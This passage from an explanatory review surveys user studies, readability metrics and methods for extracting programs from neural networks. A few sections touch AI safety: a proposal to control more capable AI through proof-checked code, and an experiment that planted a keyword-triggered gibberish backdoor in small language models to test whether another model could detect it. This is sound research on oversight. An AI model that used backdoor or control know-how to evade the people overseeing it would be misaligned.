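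The analysis covers 144 participants. Forty learned from practice and feedback alone, 62 also got explanations from the language models, and 42 got short explanations by experts. They then chose tests for new circuits and for two similar problems, finding a blockage in water pipes and a number in a sorted list. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41). Ai and colleagues registered this analysis in advance, which makes it more reliable than a pattern noticed afterwards, but groups of this size could miss a small benefit.

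Ai and colleagues then looked at the 56 participants who had done well on their first question. In this subgroup, people with expert explanations chose better tests for the circuits than people with no explanation or one written by a language model. The advantage over no explanation was large, about one standard deviation, but only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Ai and colleagues describe these results as exploratory. They suggest that the expert explanations worked better because they were brief and concentrated on the main rule, while the language models' were longer and more elaborate. The language models that graded the explanations did not penalise the extra complexity, so their grades were a poor guide to whether people would learn anything.

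### Programmers reading synthesized code

Changing a rule is harder than applying it, a concern Muggleton and colleagues trace back to Clancey. He asked in 1983 whether a plain list of if-then rules is adequate for storing expert knowledge when people other than the list's author have to modify it. Nazari, Huang and colleagues (2023) set tasks closer to a programmer's work, including debugging, in *Explainable Program Synthesis by Localizing Specifications*.

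Their method explains a part of a program by working out what the specification requires of it. Suppose a user wants a function that returns 3 for the inputs (1, 2), 5 for (2, 3) and 2 for (1, 0). A synthesizer might produce this:

```
if x >= y: return x + 1
else:      return x + y
```

Only the last example reaches the first branch, so the requirement on `x + 1`, called its subspecification, is just that it returns 2 for the inputs (1, 0). The expression `y + 2` would work equally well. A reader can see that only one example supports the branch and may decide to add more.

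Subspecifications can also reveal what an obscure function is for. DreamCoder, which builds up a library as it learns, wrote a sorting program with a helper function whose name was just a number. The function's subspecification requires it to return 2 for the list [2, 1] and 7 for [2, 7, 1], which suggests that it finds the largest item. When Nazari and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the function, it suggested `find_smallest_element`. Current models would probably do better, but a wrong name like this could mislead a reader more than a number would.

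Twenty doctoral students in computer science and engineering took part in the study, and 18 provided full data. Each did some tasks with subspecifications and some without. Having subspecifications improved accuracy by 90% and reduced the time taken by 34%. Accuracy improved most on a task with code from DreamCoder, where it was about 5.7 times as high. Without subspecifications, some participants said the code baffled them, and many guessed when unsure.

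In the debugging task, participants had to decide which of two programs was faulty, find the faulty expression and fix it. Those with subspecifications were more accurate, although many had struggled with an easier exercise just before. That exercise's specification required a function never to return a negative number, and the program was `x if x >= 0 else -1`. The subspecification for the first `x` was "false", which means that no replacement for that `x` can make the program correct, because the mistake is in the other branch. Only two of the 18 gave an acceptable explanation of "false".

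The participants could use any tools they liked, including a debugger, but only one ran any of the code. That person could not tell which part to examine, added print statements throughout, could not interpret the output, and failed the task. Some of the others said they could not guess sensible inputs for functions whose purpose they did not know, and some had not thought of running the code. One person's failure proves little, but tracing would not help much for anyone who, like these readers, had no expectations to compare the values with.

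These results may overstate how well the method works, because Nazari and colleagues tested their own tool on tasks inspired by the examples they had used to illustrate it. The method also needs a specification of the correct output. The Mountain Car policy has only a reward for a whole run, so the tool would have no simple requirement to show for the number 0.969.

#### Watching the search

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Program Synthesis*, tried to help people understand why a synthesizer fails to find the right program. They worked with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. In an example they give, a user wants to match numbers separated by commas, but all of the user's positive examples contain an 8 and a 9. The synthesizer returns patterns such as "contains an 8 or a 9". A user who can read that pattern can see that it is wrong and which examples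 are missing.

When the synthesizer finds no program, the tool shows which programs the synthesizer has tried, either as a sample or as a tree that groups them by structure. The user can rule out branches of the tree or tell the synthesizer to try some of them first.

Eighteen students each did one task with this tool and another with an ordinary synthesizer, with 20 minutes for each. Eleven succeeded with the new tool and five with the ordinary one, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). One of the three tasks was easy with either tool. On the two hard ones, 5 of 12 attempts succeeded with the new tool and none of 12 with the ordinary one (p = 0.037). Zhang and colleagues separated the hard tasks from the easy one while trying to explain the weaker overall result, so the result on the hard tasks deserves some caution. The new tool also gave people more control over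 the search, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that control from the effect of seeing what the synthesizer had tried.

The failures show that even a small language with short programs takes some learning. Some participants misunderstood commands such as `startwith`, and two assumed that they had to build a pattern from left to right, as in ordinary regular expressions. Eight of the 18 started with a wrong idea of the solution, and some took a long time to abandon it. People who knew regular expressions well did only slightly better than the rest with the new tool, succeeding in 5 of 7 cases compared with 6 of 11.

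Zhang and colleagues also describe Peridot, an older system that asked users questions to confirm what they wanted. Users tended to answer "yes" to everything. Shapiro's debugging method relies on a person's answers, so if the person always says yes, the search will stop at the wrong clause.

### The missing comparison with neural networks

None of these experiments compares people debugging a learned program with people debugging a neural network. The control groups studied examples, read the same code without help, or used an ordinary synthesizer. The positive results therefore show that people can learn more from a program than from raw data, and that extra information about a program can make it easier to understand, but not that faults are easier to find in a program than in a network with a good explanation. The earlier test, in which people failed to spot defective image classifiers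 from feature attributions, doesn't provide that comparison either, because it involved different people and a different task.

Michie's standard doesn't require comparing learned programs with neural networks. An ultra-strong learner only has to help people perform better than they would by studying the training data alone. A neural network could also meet the standard if a separate method explained it well enough to improve people's performance that much. Ai and colleagues say their definitions could extend to explanations of neural networks, which would let researchers test programs and networks in the same way.

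The programs in these experiments were also much smaller than many learned policies. The longest explanation in the Island Game came from seven rules, while VIPER's perfect Pong player has 384 yes/no questions. Hu and colleagues left testing their own policies with people to future work.

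## Can readability be measured without people?

Experiments with readers are slow and expensive, and testing a programmatic policy requires people who understand both programming and the task. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) suggests that this is why papers often just print a program and claim that it is interpretable. One run of a learning system can also produce a thousand programs, far too many to test on people. Several groups have therefore looked for a proxy, a measure that a computer can calculate and that correlates with how well people understand the code.

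### Running time and file size

Kohler and colleagues started from Lipton's point that working out one answer can take much more or less effort than reading the whole model. They used the time a policy takes to choose an action as a proxy for the first kind of effort, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the second. They applied these measures to about 40,000 policies they had distilled from neural networks. These included linear formulas, decision trees, small neural networks and oblique trees, in which each question compares a weighted sum with a threshold.

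Python usually runs a saved policy through a library's `predict` command, which hides most differences between policies. A tree with 4 nodes and one with 128 look almost the same when measured this way. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfolded" every policy into plain Python that does one operation at a time, like the open version of the Mountain Car policy. Unfolding also removes the advantage neural networks get from fast array operations, which a person working by hand can't use.

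After unfolding, trees took less time than neural networks, but networks could be smaller. For example, the code for a balanced tree with 127 questions needs 127 conditions and 128 outcomes, but each decision uses only seven of the questions. A network with four inputs, two layers of four neurons and two outputs fits into ten formulas, but every decision takes 40 multiplications.

No type of policy was best on every task. A neural network gave the best trade-off between reward and either proxy in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing exercise, while a tree did so in Pong. None of the policies solved Seaquest, which has 180 inputs compared with Pong's 20.

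Kohler and colleagues support their proxies by comparing them with earlier work. The time measure matches user studies in which people found trees easier to understand than equations, and the size measure matches Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to read than a deep tree. But because the two measures rank trees and networks in opposite orders, one or the other will match almost any opinion about which is easier to read. They also did not test either measure on new readers.

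Both measures also leave out much of what makes code readable. Replacing `s[0]`, `s[1]` and the three `y` variables in the Mountain Car policy with descriptive names adds 32 bytes to its three formulas, so the clearer version scores worse on size. Unfolding removes helper functions, although well-named ones can make a program easier to follow. If the number of times a loop repeats depends on the state, the unfolded program changes length from one step to the next, and Kohler and colleagues leave such programs to future work. Students who studied definitions of family relations found that short recursive programs can also be hard to read.

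As a further check, Kohler and colleagues timed how long a verifier took to prove properties of the neural networks. They generated 500 random queries for each task. A useful query might be whether a spacecraft close to the ground could ever push itself downwards. They timed only the queries where the verifier proved that the behaviour in question could never occur. Verification time rose exponentially as networks became larger and slower to run. This is weak support for the proxies, because a bigger network takes more time to run and to verify whether or not people find it harder to understand. The test also left out trees.

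### The cost of answering questions

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives a more precise way to judge models by how hard they are to check. It ranks types of model by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about their decisions. It covers models that take yes/no inputs and give a yes/no answer, such as a system that accepts or rejects papers for a journal.

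| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Linear formula | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs would have to change to reverse it? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs settle it, whatever the others are? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles it? | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give "yes"? | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

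"Easy" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Under standard assumptions, no method this fast exists for problems with the other labels. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are believed to be harder than NP-complete ones, and #P is a class of hard counting problems.

For a linear formula, the third question is easy. A computer can rank the inputs by how strongly they support the decision, then take them from the top until they settle it, which always gives a smallest set. Suppose the formula gives four inputs weights of 3, 2, 1 and 1 and accepts when the total is at least 4. If only the first two inputs are "yes", the total is 5 and the formula accepts. The first input alone guarantees a total of only 3, so both are needed to settle the decision.

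Trees are harder because an exact trace of a decision may include unnecessary questions. For example, a tree might first ask about A and then, on both branches, accept if B is true. A debugger would show that the tree checked A and then B, but B alone settles the decision. In a large tree, finding the smallest explanation may require comparing many branches.

Trees therefore rank above neural networks on all four questions, and linear formulas rank above networks on three. Neither trees nor linear formulas rank above the other overall. Barceló and colleagues also show that, under further assumptions, networks with 6 layers rank above those with 36.

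These results fit the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, but programs share this advantage only when they are written in a restricted language. Networks are difficult to interpret partly because they can represent any formula built from "and", "or" and "not". Python can express all of those formulas too, so Python programs as a class would rank no higher than neural networks.

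The ranking also concerns worst cases across a whole type of model, not particular programs. A tree with a million nodes is in an "easy" class, although nobody could read it. Yet a computer can answer all four questions about a network with ten yes/no inputs by trying all 1,024 cases. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and they acknowledge that the ranking depends on the questions chosen. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach from single decisions to a model's overall behaviour.

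### Metrics from software engineering

Software engineers have tried for decades to measure how clear code is, and they have tested their measures on people. For *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (2019), Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues asked 63 students and professional developers to read up to eight methods each, from a set of 50 Java methods taken from ten real projects. Those who said they understood a method then answered three questions about its names and the functions it called.

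The researchers compared the results with 121 metrics, including length, number of branches, indentation, quality of comments and the reader's experience. They removed metrics that largely duplicated others, and of the 73 left, 51 showed no correlation with any measure of understanding. The strongest correlations were about −0.16 on Kendall's scale, which runs from −1 to 1. Without ties, a metric with a correlation of that size orders 58% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. One of the two strongest correlations was in an unexpected direction, since people understood methods with more coherent text slightly less well.

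Combining metrics raised the correlation with correct answers to 0.37, but the predictions were still off by about one question out of three on average. Understanding also varied slightly more between people reading the same method than between methods read by the same person. Part of the reason may be that readable code can depend on unfamiliar tools. Scalabrino and colleagues give the example of four lines that fetch a web cookie. A developer can read them easily without knowing whether one of the calls might fail.

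Researchers have had more success with a newer metric called Cognitive Complexity, which adds a point for each branch or loop and extra points for nesting. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) combined ten studies containing about 24,000 human evaluations of 427 pieces of code. Code with a higher score took people longer to understand, with a correlation of 0.54. People also rated it as less understandable, but that correlation was weaker (−0.29), and the correlation with correct answers was only −0.13. People may have made up for difficult code by spending more time on it.

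Cognitive Complexity would be a poor measure of readability for many learned programs because it ignores arithmetic. The Mountain Car policy scores 2, for the two comparisons that pick the highest of its three results, and it would still score 2 if each formula had a hundred inputs. The made-up cruise control program scores higher because it has at least three branches, although it is far easier to understand.

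Muñoz Barón and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Kasto and Whalley that separated tracing code from understanding it. In a first-year programming exam, some metrics predicted how well students worked out a program's output by hand, but none significantly predicted how well they explained in plain English what a program did. So a metric that predicts whether people can trace a learned program may not predict whether they know what it is for.

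A test closer to debugging gave similarly discouraging results. In a 2023 experiment, three master's students fixed faulty Java methods, and models based on code metrics predicted how long each repair would take with an average error of about 30%. Kapitsaki, Lavazza and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven undergraduates in *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability*. They found no correlation between the metrics and repair time, and their best models had errors of 42% and 48%. The undergraduates' skills varied much more than the original three students' did. Eight methods were each fixed by only one of the several students who tried them. Both groups were tiny, but the results suggest that a metric may work only for readers with similar skills.

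### Rebuilding a program from a description

A language model can take account of names, comments and purpose, which simple counts miss. Bashir and colleagues use one to compute a score called LINT. One copy of the model reads a program and describes it in ordinary language. Another copy tries to rebuild the program from the description alone. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how similarly the original and rebuilt programs behave, and the method keeps the best of five attempts.

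If the description simply spelled out the code, even the most obscure program could be reproduced perfectly. The instructions therefore forbid programming jargon and line-by-line explanations, and a third copy of the model checks for jargon. But numbers are allowed, so a description that listed all nine numbers in the Mountain Car policy might pass the check and earn a perfect score without explaining the strategy.

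Bashir and colleagues tested LINT on ten standard tasks in the language C, such as sorting and calculating square roots. For each task they used a plain program and a deliberately obfuscated one that had won a prize in a contest for unreadable code. GPT-4 rebuilt every plain program correctly and none of the obfuscated ones, so the scores were 1.0 and 0.0. Its description of one obfuscated program included a confusing step that changes items from "normal" to "greater than normal".

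The second test used policies for *MicroRTS*, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. A search procedure had learned 20 of the policies, and people had written another 10. Bashir and colleagues made the policies harder to read by adding lines that did not affect play.

| Policies and measure of similarity | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
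| Learned, same action | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| Learned, same match result | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.490 |
| Written by people, same action | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Written by people, same match result | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The action scores are inflated because most policies spend much of the game gathering resources. A learned policy picked at random from the same set agreed with the original on 73.3% of actions and 61.5% of match results. So with 23 useless lines added, the description was no more helpful than a randomly picked policy.

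LINT clearly responds to confusing code, but these tests give little evidence about whether it can detect smaller differences in clarity between ordinary learned programs. Bashir and colleagues contrast their success with the failure of software metrics, but Scalabrino and colleagues tested whether metrics could predict what people understood, while LINT only had to detect code that someone had made confusing on purpose. The policies written by people also had an advantage, since they were public on GitHub and GPT-4 may have seen them in training.

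The score depends on the language model as well as the program. A newer model could probably rebuild some of the obfuscated C programs, which would raise their scores without making them easier for people to read. Bashir and colleagues warn that a model may have more information about strategy games than the beginners a policy is meant to teach, or less about an unusual DSL than its users. They recommend LINT as a cheap aid for designers and still regard user studies as the gold standard. They also advise against training a system to maximise the score, because it might learn to produce descriptions that only a model can decode.

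### Do people and language models find the same code hard?

LINT assumes that people can follow code that a language model can follow. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025) provide a direct test of this in *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, using the 50 Java methods and the human answers from Scalabrino and colleagues. They told GPT-5.4 to act as an average developer, asked it the same three questions about each method, and treated its answers as a prediction of whether people would get most of the questions right.

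GPT-5.4 predicted very poorly which methods people would understand, with a weighted F1 score of 0.134, where 1 is perfect. People averaged fewer than one and a half correct answers on 37 of the 50 methods, so always predicting that they would fail earns 0.629. GPT-5.4's score is close to the 0.107 earned by always predicting that people would succeed, so it must have answered most of the questions correctly for nearly every method, even with its reasoning switched off. It understood code that people did not, although it was told to behave like an average developer. Language models can also write the weights of small neural policies directly, but that doesn't make those weights readable to people.

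There is better evidence that language models and people react to the same details. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) studied short constructions that often mislead programmers, such as `R = 3 + V1++`, which uses the value of `V1` and then adds 1 to it. The study measured how unexpected each token was to a language model by the token's perplexity, which is 1 divided by the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and one with a probability of 0.002 has a perplexity of 500.

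The researchers compared these figures with recordings of the brain activity of 24 people reading the same code. Perplexity correlated with the strength of a brain response associated with confusion at 0.47 in the confusing versions, but at only 0.05 in the clean ones. When they used peaks in perplexity to search for confusing code, they found 64% of the known examples. A tool could use these peaks to point out awkward lines in a learned program, but it would probably miss the fault in the Mountain Car policy, where no single line is confusingly written.

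Language models also do somewhat better when they compare two pieces of code. De Silva and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 which of two methods was easier to understand, and its choices predicted people's test results better than a simple baseline did, with scores of 0.558 and 0.440. But it was worse than the baseline at identifying deceptive methods, which people thought they understood but did not. When the method that seemed clearer was also the more deceptive one, the study's two language models chose wrongly about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. This is a serious weakness for judging learned programs, whose readable syntax can already lead people to trust them too much.

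Models trained to compare methods did much better. One that used features such as length and number of loops scored 0.886 on pairs of methods it had not seen in training. That is surprisingly high, because the same kind of model could not beat the baseline when it judged methods one at a time, and it had only 50 methods to learn from. If the result holds up on new code, a designer could use such a model to choose between two learned policies that earn the same reward. The model would first need testing on learned code, because it was trained only on Java written by people.

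## Can a trained network be turned into a program?

Distillation trains a program to imitate a network's actions, but the program may reach those actions by a different method. A more ambitious plan is to examine the network's internals, work out which algorithm it has learned, and write it as code. If this worked for every network, engineers could train networks as they do now and then debug them as software.

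### The proposal

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed turning trained networks into programs as part of a plan for controlling AI systems more capable than people. Powerful computers would run only code that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification, and people would stay in charge of the specification. Language models look far too messy inside for such proofs, so a network would do the learning and ordinary code would replace it before anyone relied on the result.

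Tegmark and Omohundro argue that networks learn well because they are differentiable, which lets gradient descent guide their training. Gradient descent can't guide a search through Python programs in the same way. Once training is over, differentiability no longer helps, and a network is only one of many ways to do a calculation. They conclude that verified code that does the same calculation should perform just as well.

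The plan's weak point is its assumption that there is code that does what the network does and that a person or a verifier can follow. A network can learn a task without any guarantee that such code exists. Anyone can write out a network's multiplications and additions in Python, but that program would behave exactly like the network and be just as hard to understand. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that scientists can write down how they predict the motion of objects under gravity. But most people recognise their friends' faces without being able to say how.

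The code could come from a language model that writes it directly, or from an AI system that extracts it from a trained network's weights. The direct route has advanced quickly. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, 2025) tested whether language models could take a formal specification and write code with a proof that it meets the specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. Unlike this route, extraction doesn't need a formal specification, only a network that has learned from examples.

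### Extracting code from a recurrent network

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, another team that includes Tegmark, automated the extraction for small recurrent networks. These read a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ), yᵢ = g(hᵢ).

Here xᵢ is the current input, hᵢ is the hidden state, yᵢ is the output, and f and g are small networks. The method, MIPS, has four steps:

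1. Search for the smallest network that does the task perfectly on test data.
2. Simplify its weights. Stretching or rotating the hidden state changes no outputs if the weights change to compensate, so the same network can take many forms. MIPS looks for a form with simple numbers and rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer.
3. Find the discrete states. If the hidden state takes values such as 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, each is a multiple of 1.5 plus 0.2, so they can stand for the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. Four tight clusters can stand for two bits.
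4. Fit formulas. Now that the states are bits or integers, f and g are lookup tables, and MIPS searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce them.

For adding two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, and MIPS produced a program that comes to this with descriptive names:

```
for bit1, bit2 in pairs_of_bits:
    output = carry ^ bit1 ^ bit2
    carry  = carry + bit1 + bit2 > 1
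```

The symbol `^` gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The program uses the carrying method that children learn at school, applied to binary digits. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny to prove that it correctly adds any two binary numbers, including ones longer than the network ever saw. They had to do some of that work by hand, but the example covers every step of the plan, from learning through extraction to proof. It helps that everyone agrees on the specification of addition.

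The simplification step makes extracted programs much easier to read. One network learned to add up the last five numbers it had read. Without simplification, the extracted program keeps five variables that start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0. It updates them with lines such as `next_d = -b + e - x + 472` and outputs 483 − d. If the first input is 7, d becomes 476 and the output is 7, which is correct, but the reason isn't apparent from the code. With simplification, the program stores the last five inputs and adds them together. A programmer can step through either version in a debugger, and both would pass the same tests.

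MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when it had to infer the rule from examples. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, though newer language models would probably do much better. MIPS's score measures only how well it extracts programs from trained networks, because Michaud and colleagues had dropped every task that their networks could not learn perfectly. MIPS managed addition in binary but not in bases 3 to 7, and running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8.

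Some failures came from noise in the hidden states, which put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, so no simple formula fitted it. Others came from networks that stored information as continuous quantities, for example when finding the most frequent number in a list. MIPS cannot express these quantities because it assumes that a network moves between discrete states.

### Superposition

When the networks MIPS handled stored several integers, they usually used as many hidden-state dimensions as there were integers. Larger networks often have to represent more features than they have dimensions, which they do by letting the features overlap (superposition).

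Suppose a network can store only two numbers to record whether a text mentions a cat, a bridge or a tax. It could represent "cat" as (1, 0), "bridge" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "tax" as (−0.5, −0.87). To check for a feature, the network multiplies the stored numbers by that feature's numbers and adds the results. If the text mentions only a cat, the check for "cat" gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. If the text mentions a cat and a bridge, the network stores the sum, (0.5, 0.87), and the checks for "cat" and "bridge" each give only about 0.5. This method therefore works well as long as the features rarely occur together.

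Extracting a program is difficult because neither stored number has a single meaning. A converter could call the first one `v1` and produce correct code, but `v1` would combine evidence for a cat with evidence against a bridge and a tax. Formula-fitting also works best when each input and output is a separate quantity. If Cammarata is right that networks are cleaner than researchers used to think, this obstacle may be smaller than it seemed.

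#### From program to weights

Tracr, the compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights, lets researchers study superposition in a network whose program they already have. Each variable gets its own dimensions, so a compiled model starts with no superposition. One model, which calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x", uses 14 dimensions at each position. After researchers trained a compression step to reduce these to six, the model performed essentially as well. With eight dimensions, the compressed model mostly kept the important variables separate, dropped the irrelevant letters, and overlapped the variables for different positions.

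More troublingly, a compressed sorting model remained almost perfectly accurate, but its intermediate results no longer matched those of the original program. The original counts how many numbers in the list are smaller than each one and uses that count as the number's place in the sorted list. The compressed model seemed to store each target place as a single quantity instead of using a separate slot for each possible place. *Tracr* reports that this happened even though the training rewarded the model for matching the original's intermediate results and could change only the compression. A programmer debugging the compressed model with the original source code would have a partly wrong description of how it works.

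Researchers also use compiled models to test extraction methods, since they can compare the result with the original program. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) mentions two collections, with 121 and 86 programs, and a way to translate compiled models into ones whose weights look more like those of trained networks. *Tracr* recommends treating such tests as a minimum requirement, because a tool that works on compiled models may still fail on trained ones.

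### Training a transformer for extraction

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) design a transformer that can't use superposition. Their Discrete Transformer builds on Transformer Programs, the constrained transformers that convert into Python, but its variables are single numbers that can take any value. Each attention head can only copy a value from one position to another. All other calculation happens in tiny networks, which usually read two variables and output one, and in a final weighted sum. Annealing the temperature from 10 to 0.1 makes each component settle on definite variables.

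The extraction method tests whether each attention head always copies from a fixed distance back, or always copies the largest or smallest of the last few values. For each tiny network, it records inputs and outputs and applies symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits them. It then starts from the output and replaces each variable with its formula until only the original inputs remain.

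In one task, the program has to output 1 if the last two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. With descriptive names and two copies of the same variable combined, the extracted calculation is:

```
v = 3.57*(previous - 0.41)*(current - 0.41) - 0.61
output = -0.56*v + 0.17*current + 0.17*previous
```

This looks as obscure as the Mountain Car policy, but multiplying it out makes the odd numbers almost exactly cancel. Algebra software reduces it to

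output = current + previous − 2 × current × previous,

which anyone can check on all four possible inputs. The Mountain Car policy has no such hidden simplicity.

On the 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the extracted programs were fully accurate on 20, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also worked on five tasks with continuous quantities, such as a swinging weight that gradually slows down, which MIPS can't handle. Accuracy on the failed tasks ranged from 2% for motion in a magnetic field to 99% for binary addition. The binary addition program still had not recovered the rule for addition, for which MIPS had found an exact method. The overall figures also somewhat overstate the method's success, because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, such as recognising palindromes.

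The extracted program depends on the network's design as well as the task. To find the larger of two numbers, the transformer normally learned to calculate y + ReLU(x − y). Without the tiny networks, an attention head learned to copy the larger number instead. Extra components make the code longer. A four-layer transformer needed 78 lines to add two numbers, though a penalty on unnecessary outputs cut this to 22.

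Zhang and colleagues accept that their design gives up some power in exchange for readability. Because each component reads so few values, the model may need more layers to combine information from longer sequences. Their method also does not extract programs from transformers already trained in the usual way.

### Reading back a network that a language model wrote

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of a small neural network directly, in a single reply and without tools. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated these experiments in a three-day sprint and also tried to turn the weights back into code (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026).

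Their main example was a miniature version of Breakout on a 10-by-10 grid. The network has 600 inputs recording the positions of six kinds of object, two layers of 32 units, and six possible actions, for a total of 20,486 weights. Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307 in three runs. In MIT's tests, a network of the same shape scored only 25 after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning, but that training was probably badly tuned, since other researchers have reported scores of about 680.

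Astra also wrote networks for two altered versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one upside down, and they were as good as its network for the normal game. The normal network scored almost nothing on either altered version, so Astra was not simply recalling a network from its training data.

In the Breakout network that the team examined, only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero, and only six of the 32 units in the first layer do anything. Two of the six track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Its incoming weights are so large that its units act like on/off switches.

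To turn this network into Python, the team gave Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra, separately, its weights and the game's rules and source code. The team let both models analyse the weights with Python but told them not to run the network or simulate the game. Claude Opus 5.5 finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four. Each program chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states that the team tested. Both models also noticed that the network ignores the bricks, which a programmer might not guess from its score. Even when the team told them nothing about the game, both models produced programs that matched the network.

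The same two models decompiled Breakout networks written by Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.5. These networks scored 336, 14 and 1 respectively. The decompiled programs matched the networks in every tested state, even where they made mistakes. This matters for debugging because a program that silently corrected the mistakes would hide the faults an engineer was looking for.

The weights that language models write look very different from those that training produces:

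| Breakout network | Weights in use | Median size | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 6% | 30 | 108 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | nearly all | 0.08 | below 9 |

The two decompilers could read back the written networks because each network encoded an explicit plan. Astra had described its design when it wrote the weights, and both decompilers recovered that design. Astra had in effect compiled a program by hand, as Tracr does automatically.

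Goworek and colleagues also tried a task with no obvious plan: recognising handwritten digits without seeing any example images. Astra's networks combined detectors for strokes and loops with several hand-drawn versions of each digit. They averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 97% for a network of the same shape trained on 60,000 images. Even a simple method that compares each image with the average picture of each digit scored 82%. Astra could describe a 9 well enough to draw one, but its networks recognised only about a fifth of the 9s.

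This limits how much the Breakout result helps Tegmark and Omohundro's plan. Extraction would be most useful where a network has learned something nobody could have programmed. In Breakout, training a network had no benefit because Astra wrote a better policy directly in Python, which scored 696 compared with an average of 457 for its networks.

The result shows that a computation can be legible without being written as code. A language model could easily read a sparse network in which each unit had one job, while the unsimplified program for adding five numbers is hard to follow even though it is ordinary Python. Legibility depends on how the parts of a computation divide up the work, as well as on whether it is written as code. But all the readers were language models, and the team did not test whether people could follow the weights or the extracted programs.

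### Networks trained in the ordinary way

Goworek and colleagues do not report giving the decompilers a Breakout network trained by reinforcement learning, which would be the obvious comparison. They asked models to read trained networks and describe them, an easier task than writing equivalent code.

Astra and Opus 5.5 correctly named the game for all four trained networks in each of three runs, and their accuracy fell to chance when the team shuffled the weights. Much of the information that identifies the game is visible in a picture of the first layer, which has larger weights wherever an object used to appear. The team therefore trained networks on three new games. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes and named the game, but incorrectly inferred that the player collects moles by stepping on them. The player actually whacks a mole by choosing the "do nothing" action.

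The team also trained small language models to produce gibberish whenever they saw a particular keyword. Astra identified the altered model in all ten runs when the bad examples had been present throughout training, and in seven of ten when they came only at the end. It never found the keyword or described the behaviour. In these tests, the models inspecting the weights had to read them as text without running any code, whereas the decompilers could use Python, which may explain part of the difference in results.

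Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They extracted programs from small transformers with a standard design and ordinary training. They first rewrote each whole network as a program in a dialect of RASP, giving every path through the network its own variable to separate what the residual stream had mixed together. The rewriting is exact if the operation that rescales the numbers in each layer can be replaced by a simpler linear one.

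The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. A one-layer transformer trained to find the most frequent letter in a text became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer one became a program of 16,201,616 lines. The method then removes parts of the program and checks whether the answers change. Both programs shrank to the same three lines, which count the letters and choose the one with the highest count.

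Another transformer learned which symbols may come next in a sequence of nested brackets, at most four deep. Its program counts the opening and closing brackets so far. It allows another opening bracket while fewer than four are open, a closing bracket while at least one is open, and the end of the sequence only when the two counts are equal. The program has four lines, but one calls a learned function that matched nothing in the researchers' library. The researchers worked out what the function does from its outputs on sample inputs.

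Successful extraction depended strongly on whether the transformer had learned a general method. Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. When a model also worked on the longer inputs, they extracted a program for all eight algorithmic tasks and for nine of 14 tasks like the bracket one. They failed on all six tasks where the model did not work on the longer inputs. They count an extraction as successful if the program matches the network's answers on at least 90% of inputs, so a proof about the program would not necessarily hold for the network. To get that guarantee, an engineer would have to run the program instead of the network, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose.

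Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to have a short program of this kind, because it learns from such varied data. It may contain short programs for particular tasks. One program they extracted copies a sequence by finding where the current symbol appeared earlier and repeating what came next. Researchers have found components in real language models that do the same.

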